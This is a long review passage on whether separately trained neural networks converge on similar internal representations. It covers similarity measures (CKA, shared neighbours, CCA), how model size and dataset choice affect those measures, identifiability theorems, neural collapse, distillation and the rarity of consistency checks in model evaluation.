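Models of matter offer another test, since the same physical laws govern everything they describe. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models whose inputs included the positions of atoms, molecules written as strings of characters, and protein sequences. Its main score was a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both representations.

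In one experiment, researchers measured how accurately models predicted the energies of 1,000 materials. The models' training data used different reference energies, so the researchers first used a linear formula to predict each energy from the number of atoms of each element, then subtracted that prediction. Models with lower errors after this correction had representations more similar to that of UMA Medium, the most accurate model.

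Shared training data could produce the same trend. The test materials came from OMat24, a dataset that UMA Medium and many of the other models were trained on. Training on OMat24 would make a model more accurate on these materials and could also make it more like UMA Medium. Edamadaka and colleagues found that, on materials like these, models with the same training data were more alike than models with the same architecture. They also found the trend within families of models, including one trained on OMat24 in three sizes. This result is harder to attribute to training data, but it involves few models.

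In two other tests, accuracy and similarity of representation did not go together. On a dataset of small organic molecules, the model MACE-OFF predicted energies well, but its representation differed from those of the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that it had specialized too narrowly, since a competing model did much better on a broader set of molecules. On larger molecules unlike most of the training data, nearly all the models predicted energies poorly, yet their representations contained almost the same information. These representations grouped by architecture instead of training data, and the researchers conclude that they lacked the same important chemical information.

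### How model size inflates similarity scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger models can receive higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated. One cause is width. For two tables of independent random numbers, each with $N$ inputs and $d$ units, linear CKA averages roughly

$$\frac{d}{N+d}.$$

With 1,024 inputs, the chance level is 0.11 for a width of 128 units, 0.50 for 1,024 and 0.80 for 4,096. Real representations vary mainly in fewer directions than they have units, so their chance level is lower, but it still tends to rise with width. The chance level for shared neighbours does not depend on width.

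Depth has a similar effect when researchers report only the best-matching pair of layers, because a deeper model has more pairs and so more chances of a high score. In the same way, one roll of a die averages 3.5, but the highest of ten rolls averages 5.8.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, then repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. Many shuffles show which scores arise by chance. If $\tau$ is a threshold that chance exceeds only 5% of the time, the calibrated version of a score $s$ is

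$$\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.56 if the threshold is 0.10, but only 0.20 if the threshold is 0.50.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same kind of Wikipedia data as Huh and colleagues. It reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that depends mainly on short distances showed no agreement after the correction. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, which holds that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They describe the CKA trend as largely gone, though a correlation of 0.45 could still reflect a weak trend.

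### The choice of inputs

A neighbour score also depends on which other inputs are in the collection. In a small, varied collection, the nearest neighbour of a car photograph may be the only other vehicle, so two models can easily have the same nearest neighbour. In a collection of millions, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for a vision model, and a caption that names the same make of car for a language model.

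In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues enlarged the collection to test this. With ten neighbours, agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. The lower score was still far above chance, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection, agreement between vision and language stayed roughly constant. The researchers conclude that the models agree on broad categories but not on finer distinctions.

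Better language models also no longer shared more neighbours with the vision model when the researchers counted ten neighbours among a million items. The trend returned when they counted 1% of the items, or about 10,000 neighbours.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute at least part of the fall to the size of the collection, because ten neighbours cover a shorter distance in a denser collection. In collections of 256 to 16,384 images, each doubling typically lowered the ten-neighbour score by about 33% for a vision model paired with a language model, and by 14% for two vision models. For two copies of Pythia-410M trained from different seeds, the score fell by less than 1%. A larger collection therefore makes the test stricter, but the copies of one language model still did far better on it than the independently built models.

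Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models did not continue the original trend on four tests of knowledge and reasoning. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement with vision models less accurately than the newer models' average did. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) replied in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that the trend holds for newer models when captions describe the images well. They compared 21 language models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with the share of neighbours each model had in common with a vision model.

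| Captions | Correlation with MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Short and computer-generated (CC3M) | 0.26 |
| Short and noisy, from Wikipedia (WIT) | 0.46 |
| Long and human-written (DOCCI) | 0.66 |
| DOCCI captions cut to a tenth of their length | 0.59 |

The last row shows that length alone doesn't explain the difference. On the full DOCCI captions, the correlation was 0.73 for a science test but not significant for mathematics problems. Herbst and colleagues conclude that agreement with vision models may reflect knowledge about the world more than general ability.

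Their reply restores the trend only at the original scale, since they also counted ten neighbours among 1,024 items. They also found that, with good captions, separately trained vision and language models could share slightly more than 30% of their neighbours, compared with about 50% for models of the same kind. The separately trained models even outscored CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, so a high neighbour score does not directly measure how well a system connects images with text.

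Koepke and colleagues found that vision and language models agreed less than vision models did with each other, even with detailed captions. A language model wrote the captions for ImageNet photographs, and agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. Measured by CKA, agreement between vision and language models was 83% to 92% of the agreement between vision models. Measured by the rank correlation of all distances, it was only 51% to 58%. The researchers think the remaining disagreement is mainly about fine detail, but their other figures support this less clearly. Agreement was about 84% of the vision models' level for the arrangement of categories, and 77% to 85% for the arrangement of images within a category.

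Many good captions can fit the same image. When Koepke and colleagues added several captions for each image, the usual neighbour score fell, partly because other captions of the same image filled the list of neighbours. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) similarly argues that the models alone are unlikely to explain their agreement, because a representation depends on both the model and the data it processes.

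### How the criterion changes the verdict

Shi and colleagues argue that these studies reach different conclusions partly because they test different claims. If the distances between all inputs are the same in two models, each input must also have the same neighbours in both, but the neighbours can match even when the distances differ. The idealized proof by Huh and colleagues concerns all distances, while their main evidence concerns neighbours.

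*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* uses another criterion, the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the inputs by links with the smallest possible total length. It reports that these trees become more alike as models grow, and takes this as evidence of global agreement. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so most of the tree score repeats the neighbour score.

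They also ask whether calibration removed a real trend in CKA. The layers with the highest chance scores tend to determine the threshold for the best pair of layers, and these may not be the layers that match best. If the raw score rises from 0.60 for a small model to 0.70 for a large one while the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.50, the calibrated score falls from 0.50 to 0.40. To see whether this happens in practice, they calculated the rank correlation between CKA and model size in four families of language models, averaged over the vision models.

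| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration hardly changed the scores from a version of CKA with a chance level of zero. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, calibration also did not change the direction of the ordinary CKA trend in any of the four families.

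These results don't establish convergence on distances, which Shi and colleagues conclude remains an open question. The results were calculated using Huh and colleagues' method of limiting unusually large activity values. Without that step, the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layers reversed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA, and from 0.84 to −0.92 for shared neighbours. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, so even a perfect increase with size would occur by chance one time in six.

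They also considered whether vision and language models might put distances in the same order but use different scales. If so, an increasing curve should convert one model's distances into the other's much better than a straight line. The curve typically explained only about 0.1% more of the difference. The models' distances therefore differed in ways that a change of scale can't explain.

### Possible causes of agreement

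Even if the trend is real, its cause is uncertain. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) points out that most of the evidence is observational. Developers choose each model's size, data, architecture and training method rather than assigning them at random. More capable models are often larger, and many learn from overlapping collections of web pages. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that models could also become more alike because developers prefer human-like systems and architectures that suit existing hardware.

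Untrained language models, like untrained vision networks, can be alike because they share an architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights and reports an average CKA of 0.864 before training and 0.612 after it. It attributes the remaining agreement to shared architecture and the shared statistics of language. The figures alone can't confirm this explanation, because training might remove one source of agreement and add another. Agreement among the trained models was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

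To separate these causes, researchers would need to train many large models with randomly assigned data, architectures and sizes. Smaller experiments can vary one factor at a time, and in Umar and Laio's linear networks, lower test error sometimes came with less agreement. Existing comparisons of large models show that performance and agreement often rise together under some criteria, but they can't show that improving a model's performance would make its representation more like those of other models.

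A trend across models also doesn't show what any one model has learned. On DOCCI, the correlation of 0.66 between MMLU scores and agreement leaves about 56% of the variation in agreement unexplained, and MACE-OFF was accurate without resembling its competitors. A model could also match the others and still have a poor representation, as the models of matter did for molecules whose energies they couldn't predict.

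## Conditions and training methods that make representations repeat

A representation is identifiable if the available evidence determines it up to a stated equivalence. Identifiability theorems give conditions under which a network's outputs are enough evidence. These conditions can help explain why models' representations agree, which comparisons of finished models do not explain.

### Identical output probabilities

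Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, study networks whose last step is linear. Such a network turns an input $x$ into a representation $h(x)$ of $M$ values and stores a vector $w_y$ of the same length for every possible label $y$. It then gives each label the probability

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_y^{\mathsf T}h(x))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(w_{y'}^{\mathsf T}h(x))}.$$

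Most image classifiers end this way. So do language models such as GPT-2, whose labels are the tokens that could come next. The theorem concerns two networks that assign the same probability to every label for every input. Under one further condition, their representations differ only by an invertible linear map, whatever their earlier layers do. The proof takes four steps:

1. In the ratio of the probabilities of two labels, $a$ and $b$, the denominators cancel. The logarithm of the ratio is therefore $(w_a - w_b)^{\mathsf T}h(x)$.
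2. The second network, with representation $h'$ and label vectors $w'$, has the same ratio, so $(w_a - w_b)^{\mathsf T}h(x) = (w'_a - w'_b)^{\mathsf T}h'(x)$.
3. Choosing $M$ pairs of labels gives $M$ such equations. With the differences between label vectors as the columns of $L$ and $L'$, the equations become $L^{\mathsf T}h(x) = L'^{\mathsf T}h'(x)$.
4. If both matrices are invertible, then $h(x) = Ah'(x)$ with $A = (L^{\mathsf T})^{-1}L'^{\mathsf T}$. Because $A$ does not depend on $x$, a single linear map converts the representation of every input.

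For example, suppose a network's representation has two values, and its three labels have vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). If it gives the labels probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, the log ratios against the third label are $\log 2$ and 0, so the representation must be (0.69, 0). A second network with vectors (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) must have the representation (0.35, 0) to give the same probabilities. Without the second label, the probabilities would determine the first value, but the second could be anything.

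The further condition, called diversity, is that $L$ and $L'$ are invertible for some choice of pairs. This requires at least $M + 1$ labels. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, far more than the 769 needed for the 768-value representation of its smallest version. A digit classifier with 128 units and ten labels has too few. The condition also excludes the appended information in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, because a head that doesn't use a unit has a zero for it in every label vector, and $L$ is then not invertible.

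The theorem requires both networks to assign the same probability to every label, including the very unlikely ones, which is a much stronger condition than equal accuracy. Even then, their representations match only up to a linear map, so they can still differ in which inputs are nearest neighbours.

Roeder and colleagues tested how closely a linear map relates the representations of two trained networks. They used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which gives an average correlation of 1 when the relationship is exact. In a simulation with 18 labels and a two-value representation, the average correlation between two networks rose to its maximum during training. On CIFAR-10, they trained networks to match the top part of a photograph to its bottom part. Agreement rose with more training, more data and greater network width, which ranged from 64 to 8,192 hidden units.

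They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found much higher correlations in the last layer than in three earlier ones. This result fits the theorem but doesn't follow from it, because models of different sizes don't have identical outputs.

### Nearly identical probabilities

Separately trained networks almost never give exactly the same probabilities, so the theorem matters in practice only if it also holds approximately. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, show that this depends on how one measures closeness. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

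$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,p') = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p'(y)},$$

averaged over inputs. It weights each label by its probability, so differences between unlikely labels hardly count. Suppose two networks see a photograph of a truck:

| Network | Truck | Automobile | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.8% | 0.19% | 0.01% |
| B | 99.8% | 0.01% | 0.19% |

The KL divergence is only 0.005, but the log ratio of automobile to horse is 2.94 in network A and −2.94 in network B. The first step of the proof shows that these log ratios constrain the representation. If both networks made the two unlikely labels ten times less likely, the divergence would fall to about 0.0005, but the log ratios would stay the same.

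Nielsen and colleagues prove this in general. They construct two networks that place each class in a cluster near its label vector but arrange the clusters in different orders. Lengthening the label vectors makes both networks more confident without moving the representations.

| Length of label vectors | KL divergence | Average CCA correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
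| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The outputs become almost identical by this measure, yet the representations still have almost no linear relationship to each other. Similarly, when every training input has one correct label, two networks can both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers, and still have very different representations.

A similar rearrangement appeared in ordinary training. The researchers trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with only two values in the last representation, so that they could plot it. In one run, the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another, between the automobiles and the horses. The two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their representations had an average CCA correlation of 0.55. Networks with nearly equal losses can therefore have different representations. However,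 the KL divergence between the runs was about 1.1, which is too large for them to be a natural example of networks with nearly equal probabilities. Fitting ten classes into two dimensions may also make rearrangements more common than in a wider layer.

A measure that gives unlikely labels more weight does guarantee that networks with sufficiently close outputs have similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues first proposed such a measure, based on the variance of differences in log-probability. If this distance is at most $\epsilon$, their dissimilarity score for the representations is at most $2M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the number of values in each representation. The score is informative only below 1, so $\epsilon$ must be less than $1/(2M)$, which is 0.25 for two values and 0.00065 for 768. None of the CIFAR-10 networks had outputs close enough for the guarantee to apply. In a simpler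 task with points on a plane, wider networks were closer in both output and representation, consistent with the wide-network results of Morcos and colleagues.

A simpler measure followed in Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. Logits are the scores $w_y^{\mathsf T}h(x)$ that a network converts into probabilities. The researchers shift each input's logits so that they average zero, then take the mean squared distance $d^2$ between the two networks' lists of logits. They prove that

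$$\text{average CCA correlation} \ge 1 - \frac{d^2}{M\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the variance of one network's logits along the weakest of the $M$ directions in which they vary. With ten values, $\mu = 0.5$ and $d^2 = 0.25$, the correlation must be at least 0.95. If the weakest direction had a variance of only 0.05, the guarantee would fall to 0.5. Faint directions in the representation are therefore the hardest to determine from outputs.

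One might hope to return to the KL divergence by requiring that no label's probability falls below some minimum $\tau$. In that case,

$$d^2 \le \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

If the minimum token probability is 0.1%, the multiplier is about 190,000, so a divergence of 0.0001 guarantees only that $d^2$ is below 19. With 50,000 tokens, the minimum can't exceed 1 in 50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. Cross-entropy training may still produce similar representations, but the reason would have to be something other than this bound, such as how gradient descent behaves early in training.

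### Layers before the last one

Both sets of results cover only the last representation, which the head uses linearly. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extend the theory to earlier layers, where the head includes everything that follows. They assume that the final outputs are the same in every run, and that the head changes distances by a limited amount. If it never stretches or shrinks small distances by more than a factor of $1 + \ell$, two representations match up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most

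$$c\,\Delta\sqrt{2\ell+\ell^2},$$

where $c$ and $\Delta$ don't depend on the network.

When $\ell = 0$, the head preserves small distances exactly and the error is zero. The guarantee weakens quickly as $\ell$ grows, with the square root reaching 0.14 when the head may change distances by 1% and 0.46 when it may change them by 10%.

The condition is plausible for an autoencoder, which needs most of the information in the representation to reproduce its input, but much harder for a classifier to meet. If two photographs of the same bird differ only in their background and the head gives both the same output, the head has shrunk the distance between their representations to zero. A classifier that discards irrelevant detail only in its last few layers will therefore violate the condition at earlier layers. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is difficult to test, and argue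 indirectly that common training techniques bring networks closer to meeting it. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization.

They checked the consequences on pairs of trained networks with the same architecture and training data. The table gives the average error left after the best possible alignment, as a fraction of the representation's diameter.

| Pair | Reordering | Rotation and scaling | Any linear map |
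|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, two runs | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| ResNet-18, two runs | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

Rotation removes much of the mismatch, and allowing any linear map removes only a little more. But an error of 15% of the diameter is not negligible, because the diameter is the greatest distance between any two inputs and most pairs are closer together.

Nelson and colleagues also tried to remove the rotation without comparing the networks. They used independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for axes along which a representation's values are as statistically independent as possible. If two representations differ only by a rotation, and the data have such axes, running ICA separately on each should find the same axes, apart from their order and sign. ICA achieved 25% of the improvement that the best rotation gave over simple reordering for Pythia, and 40% for ResNet-18.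 Researchers who need individual units to correspond across runs can therefore recover part of that correspondence after training, without changing the network's accuracy.

### Repeatable representations and true ones

Nelson and colleagues call agreement between runs statistical identifiability, and agreement with the hidden causes of the data structural identifiability. If every run recovers the true causes up to a rotation, the runs must also agree with one another up to a rotation. But runs can agree without recovering the true causes. If every photograph of a cow in a dataset shows grass, for example, every run might learn the same direction for "cow or grass" without separating the two.

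We can conclude that matching representations are accurate only if we make assumptions about how the world produced the data. Nelson and colleagues assume that the hidden causes are statistically independent and don't follow a normal distribution, and that small changes in the causes produce roughly proportional changes in the data. A white square sliding across a black background satisfies the last assumption, because each small step turns a strip of pixels white at the front edge and a strip black at the back edge, and the strips are the same size wherever the square is. Under these assumptions, if an autoencoder reconstructs its input perfectly, applying ICA to its representation approximately recovers the causes.

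The researchers tested this on four collections of rendered and photographed images with known causes, such as an object's position and colour. The modularity score measures whether each learned value represents only one cause. Averaged over the collections, it rose from 0.39 for a plain autoencoder to 0.65 after ICA, compared with 0.59 for the best specialized method. The autoencoder with ICA was worse than the best rival at storing each cause in only one value, scoring 0.40 against 0.59. These figures show the best case, because the researchers used the known causes to choose each model's settings, which someone without that information couldn't do.

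Real data rarely come with a list of causes. The researchers used an autoencoder trained on microscope images of stained cells, in which differences between laboratory plates can look like biological effects. They trained classifiers to detect gene disruptions and tested them on plates not used in training. For the gene MTOR, the average AUC was 0.663 with the original representation, 0.690 after whitening, 0.679 after whitening and a random rotation, and 0.705 after whitening and ICA.

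The gain suggests that ICA separated some biology from technical variation, but it doesn't show that the new axes are the true causes. This is because the classifiers used decision trees, which examine one value at a time, so any rotation that gathered useful information into fewer values could have helped.

### Neural collapse

Many classifiers reach nearly the same geometry in their last representation if training continues long after they classify the training images correctly. Papyan and colleagues described this pattern in 2020 and called it neural collapse. The representations of images in the same class move towards their average. These class averages spread out until every pair is equally far apart, and the label vectors line up with them.

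This may happen because the training loss can still fall after every answer is correct, as long as the score of the correct class rises further above the others. Weight decay limits how much the network can widen this gap by enlarging its weights, so it has to use the available length of its vectors efficiently. Any spread within a class moves some of its images closer to another class, and placing two classes closer together than the rest makes them easier to confuse. If the classes are equally common, the best arrangement spaces them evenly.

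The angles follow from symmetry. If $K$ class averages have equal length, equal angles between them and a sum of zero, the cosine of each angle must be

$$\cos\theta = -\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

For ten digits this cosine is −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees. The similarity matrix of the training images then depends only on their labels. Two fully collapsed networks would therefore have a linear CKA of exactly 1 on those images, even if they had nothing else in common. The ten averages also span only nine dimensions, the largest number for which ten labels can satisfy Roeder and colleagues' diversity condition.

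Collapsed networks are both accurate on the training data and consistent with one another, but the representation they share contains very little information. In a collapsed network, a cat is as far from a dog as from a truck, and all cats are represented identically. Collapse therefore removes the variation within categories, where Mehrer and colleagues found most of the differences between networks.

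Collapse in the last layer also places few constraints on earlier layers. Earlier layers affect the loss only through their outputs, and later layers can give two images the same representation even if an earlier layer represented them differently.

Real networks collapse only approximately, and some differences remain even in the last layer. In *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, Truong and Phan (2026) trained five networks on MNIST, each with five hidden layers of 512 units, until variation within classes was very small relative to variation between them. They aligned each pair of networks with the best rotation, which left an error of about 13%. They then rotated one network's head into another's coordinates, applied it to the second network's activity, and recorded the average scores for each digit.

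Truong and Phan used these averages to identify which network the head came from. They computed the averages on one set of 1,000 images, tested them on a separate set, and were right in all 20 ordered pairs. With five networks, the probability of such a result by chance was 1 in 120, the lowest that their test could give. The differences were therefore detectable, but Truong and Phan did not test whether they affected behaviour. The study is a small preprint on an easy dataset.

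### Contrastive training on neural recordings

Neuroscientists use networks to compress recordings of many neurons into a few values. They want these representations to be both accurate and consistent, because they can learn little about the brain from a pattern that disappears when they retrain the network. Schneider, Lee and Mathis designed CEBRA for this purpose and described it in *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis* (2023).

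CEBRA uses contrastive learning. For each moment in a recording, it takes a second moment that should have a similar representation and several others chosen more freely, and the network learns to pick out the match. The match can be a moment close in time or one when the animal was doing something similar, such as running through the same part of a track. This task has the same general form as the classification in Roeder and colleagues' theorem, with candidate moments in place of labels. The diversity condition is easier to meet here than with ten fixed classes because there are many possible candidates.

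Schneider and colleagues measure consistency by fitting a linear regression from one run's representation to another's and reporting $R^2$. Recordings from different animals don't match moment by moment, so the researchers first align them by behaviour, such as position on the track. In recordings from the rat hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, CEBRA's representations were more consistent than those of several widely used alternatives and allowed more accurate decoding of the rat's position.

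Some of this agreement comes from the study design. When researchers use position to match moments during training and to align the animals, and then decode position, a high score partly reflects information they supplied. Training on closeness in time avoids this because the network never receives the position. Agreement between animals also doesn't prove that the representation matches the brain's own organization, since the same training signal could impose the same structure on each recording. Nelson and colleagues note that the theorem linking contrastive learning to true causes depends on a condition nobody can check without already knowing those causes.

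### Training networks to agree

Training can directly reward agreement between independent runs, but the evidence on such methods is limited. The closest experiments that report accuracy use knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network.

Nielsen and colleagues (2026) compared students that minimize the KL divergence from the teacher with students that minimize the squared difference in logits. They used five teachers and five students per teacher. The datasets were a synthetic one with seven labels, CIFAR-100, and SUB, a set of computer-generated bird pictures. Each bird in SUB also has an attribute, such as crest colour, which the teacher learned to represent. The last column shows how often a linear probe on the student recovered this attribute. Guessing would be right 3% of the time.

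| Dataset | Student matches | Accuracy | CCA with teacher | Attribute probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Probabilities (KL) | 99.9% | 0.58 | – |
| Synthetic | Logits | 99.9% | 0.999 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Probabilities (KL) | 48.0% | 0.52 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Logits | 49.3% | 0.76 | – |
| SUB | Probabilities (KL) | 93% | 0.42 | 6% |
| SUB | Logits | 92% | 0.99 | 72% |

Matching logits made the representations much more similar with little effect on accuracy, which fell by one percentage point on SUB and rose by 1.3 points on CIFAR-100. On SUB, the students that matched probabilities were slightly more accurate than their teachers (93% compared with 91%) but lost nearly all the information about the attribute, which a probe on the teachers recovered 92% of the time. This may help explain why Yang and Park's networks gained nothing from copying a successful network's output probabilities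 but improved when they copied its representation.

The KL divergence may not be responsible for the whole gap. On the synthetic data and SUB, the students that matched logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence than the students trained to minimize it. The students trained on KL divergence therefore hadn't reached the best solution for their own objective, and better training might have brought their representations closer to the teacher's too. If a teacher's scores for unlikely labels are mostly noise, a student that matches logits will learn the noise, a drawback that may not show up on these datasets.

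Restricting how much a network can distort distances also encourages agreement. Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders on MNIST from different starting weights, using layers that preserve distances except for their LeakyReLU units. If these units have a slope of $\alpha$ for negative inputs, a three-layer decoder can change distances by a factor of at most $1/\alpha^3$. This limit is 1.4 at a slope of 0.9 and 8 at a slope of 0.5, but a million at the slope of 0.01 that Mutlu used. As the theory predicts, pairs whose decoders distorted distances less had representations that matched better after rotation. But at a slope of 1, where agreement is most reliable, the whole network is linear and can't learn nonlinear functions.

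Distillation also doesn't make a training recipe consistent. Several students of one teacher may have similar representations because they all copied it, while a teacher trained from another seed could pass on a different representation to its own students. The same problem would affect two networks trained side by side with a penalty on their differences, since a second pair might learn a different representation. A direct test would compare students of separately trained teachers, or networks from separately trained pairs, and report their accuracy alongside that of networks trained without the penalty.

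## Why model evaluation rarely measures consistency

Researchers who introduce a new network usually report its scores on benchmarks, fixed sets of test items with known answers. Some also train the network several times and report how much the scores vary, but few compare the representations learned in each run. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023) found that even among papers about how randomness affects training with few labelled examples, only a minority compared representations instead of predictions.

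### What papers report

Papers differ in whether they report repeated runs. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers about learning from graphs (sets of points joined by links). Only some of these results include a standard deviation, and when the number of runs is unavailable, Ritzert assumes four. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, found that statistical testing was rare. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), only 16% of the papers in that review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Even those estimates may reflect only the limited number of test questions, not variation between training runs.

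Older surveys of papers found similar habits in other fields. *Run, Forest, Run?* (2020) found that four of 45 papers in predictive software engineering had rerun their models with different seeds. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) found that more than half of 85 papers on language processing used seeds in ways it considers risky, such as relying on one fixed seed.

Researchers still normally run each experiment only once in pretraining, the long first stage of training that gives a language model its general abilities. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that this is common practice because repeated runs often cost too much. *SPICE* (2026) also uses one seed per configuration and prioritizes tuning the training settings over repeating runs.

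Efforts to make research reproducible have concentrated on documentation. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) checked 56,800 papers from five conferences for seven items: pseudocode, code, open datasets, data splits, hardware, software and experimental setup. The share of papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. The number of training runs is not among the items checked. Rerunning the shared code with the original seed can reproduce the published score without showing what another seed would produce.

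Even the word "consistency" often refers to a model's outputs rather than its representations. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) proposes a measure called consistency for how stable a language model's individual predictions are across seeds. This measure would show whether equally accurate networks make different predictions, but it would miss differences in representation between networks whose predictions are the same.

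### Losses and leaderboards use only outputs

The usual training loss compares a network's outputs with the desired ones, so two networks with the same outputs have the same loss unless researchers add a penalty on the weights or internal activity.

Leaderboards also rank networks by their benchmark scores. Ritzert's leaderboard lists each method's score on each dataset, with details such as the type of method and a link to its code. A benchmark can score any network that returns answers, whatever its architecture, but comparing representations requires a second network, access to both networks' internal activity and a choice of layer. The result describes a pair of networks, so it doesn't fit naturally into a ranking of individual ones. Higher consistency also isn't always better, since networks trained with the same recipe could all learn the same mistake.

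Comparisons of outputs also have problems. In 67.1% of the papers that Ritzert analysed, at least one method had a score significantly below one that another paper had already published for it. Researchers who want better evaluations may reasonably fix such errors before they start measuring representations.

### Large models often have no second run

Large models are usually trained only once because training is expensive. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used about 1.07 trillion tokens in its experiments with 3-billion-weight models. This was too many for the researchers to repeat every configuration, so they trained extra seeds only for the one their conclusions depended on most. *ReScraper* (2026), which compares ways of cleaning web text for pretraining, measures variation between seeds only at its smallest model size, 400 million weights.

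Small models may be a poor guide to large ones. Morcos and colleagues found that wider networks were more consistent, so testing a small model could understate how consistent a larger model's representations are. But larger models' scores can still vary. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found large differences in benchmark accuracy among models with 1.3 billion weights trained from eight seeds, even when only the starting weights varied.

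The cost of training explains why researchers often train a model only once, but not why those with several runs compare only their scores. *ReScraper* trained five copies of its small model on each of two training texts, and used them to show that the difference in benchmark scores between the texts was larger than the variation between seeds. Recording the copies' activity on a few thousand sentences would have taken little compute compared with training them.

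### How similarity measures fared in ReSi

Researchers who do compare representations have to choose among many similarity measures. Nobody knows the true similarity of two trained networks, so researchers can't directly check which measure is right. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) therefore built *ReSi*, a benchmark based on cases where they had reason to expect certain networks or layers to be more alike than others. It applies six tests to 24 measures, using 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images.

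The first two tests use ten networks that differ only in their seed, which gives 45 pairs. A good measure should give lower similarity to pairs whose accuracies differ more, and to pairs whose individual outputs differ more.

Three other tests use groups of five networks, with each group trained under different conditions. Depending on the test, the groups differ in how many training labels are random, how reliably an artificial clue in the input reveals the label, or how much the training data have been altered to add variety. Networks from the same group should be more alike than networks from different groups. The sixth test compares layers within one network, where nearby layers should be more alike than distant ones.

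The table shows how five measures did on BERT, a language model that the researchers fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive. The best possible value in every column is 1.

| Measure | Accuracy gap | Output gap | Random labels | Artificial clues | Altered data | Layer order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Weighted CCA | −0.33 | −0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
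| Regression | −0.38 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Correlation of distance matrices | −0.23 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Neighbour overlap (Jaccard) | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.96 |

The gap and layer columns give rank correlations, for which guessing would average 0. The other three columns show how well the measure distinguishes pairs of networks in the same group from other pairs. For these, guessing would score the fraction of pairs in the same group, which is 0.44 with two groups of five networks and 0.17 with five groups of five.

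All five measures put BERT's layers in nearly the right order, but none does well on every test. The results also depend on the network. On an 18-layer image classifier, weighted CCA's score for layer order falls from 1.00 to 0.11, while its score for random labels rises from 0.27 to 0.81. Averaged over all the tests, linear CKA ranks first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Neighbour overlap, which divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours in the two lists, does best for images.

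Small choices in the calculation can also change the result. Two of the 24 measures find the best rotation between representations and differ only in whether they first scale both to the same overall size. On BERT's random-label test, the one with scaling scores 0.49 and the one without scores 0.86.

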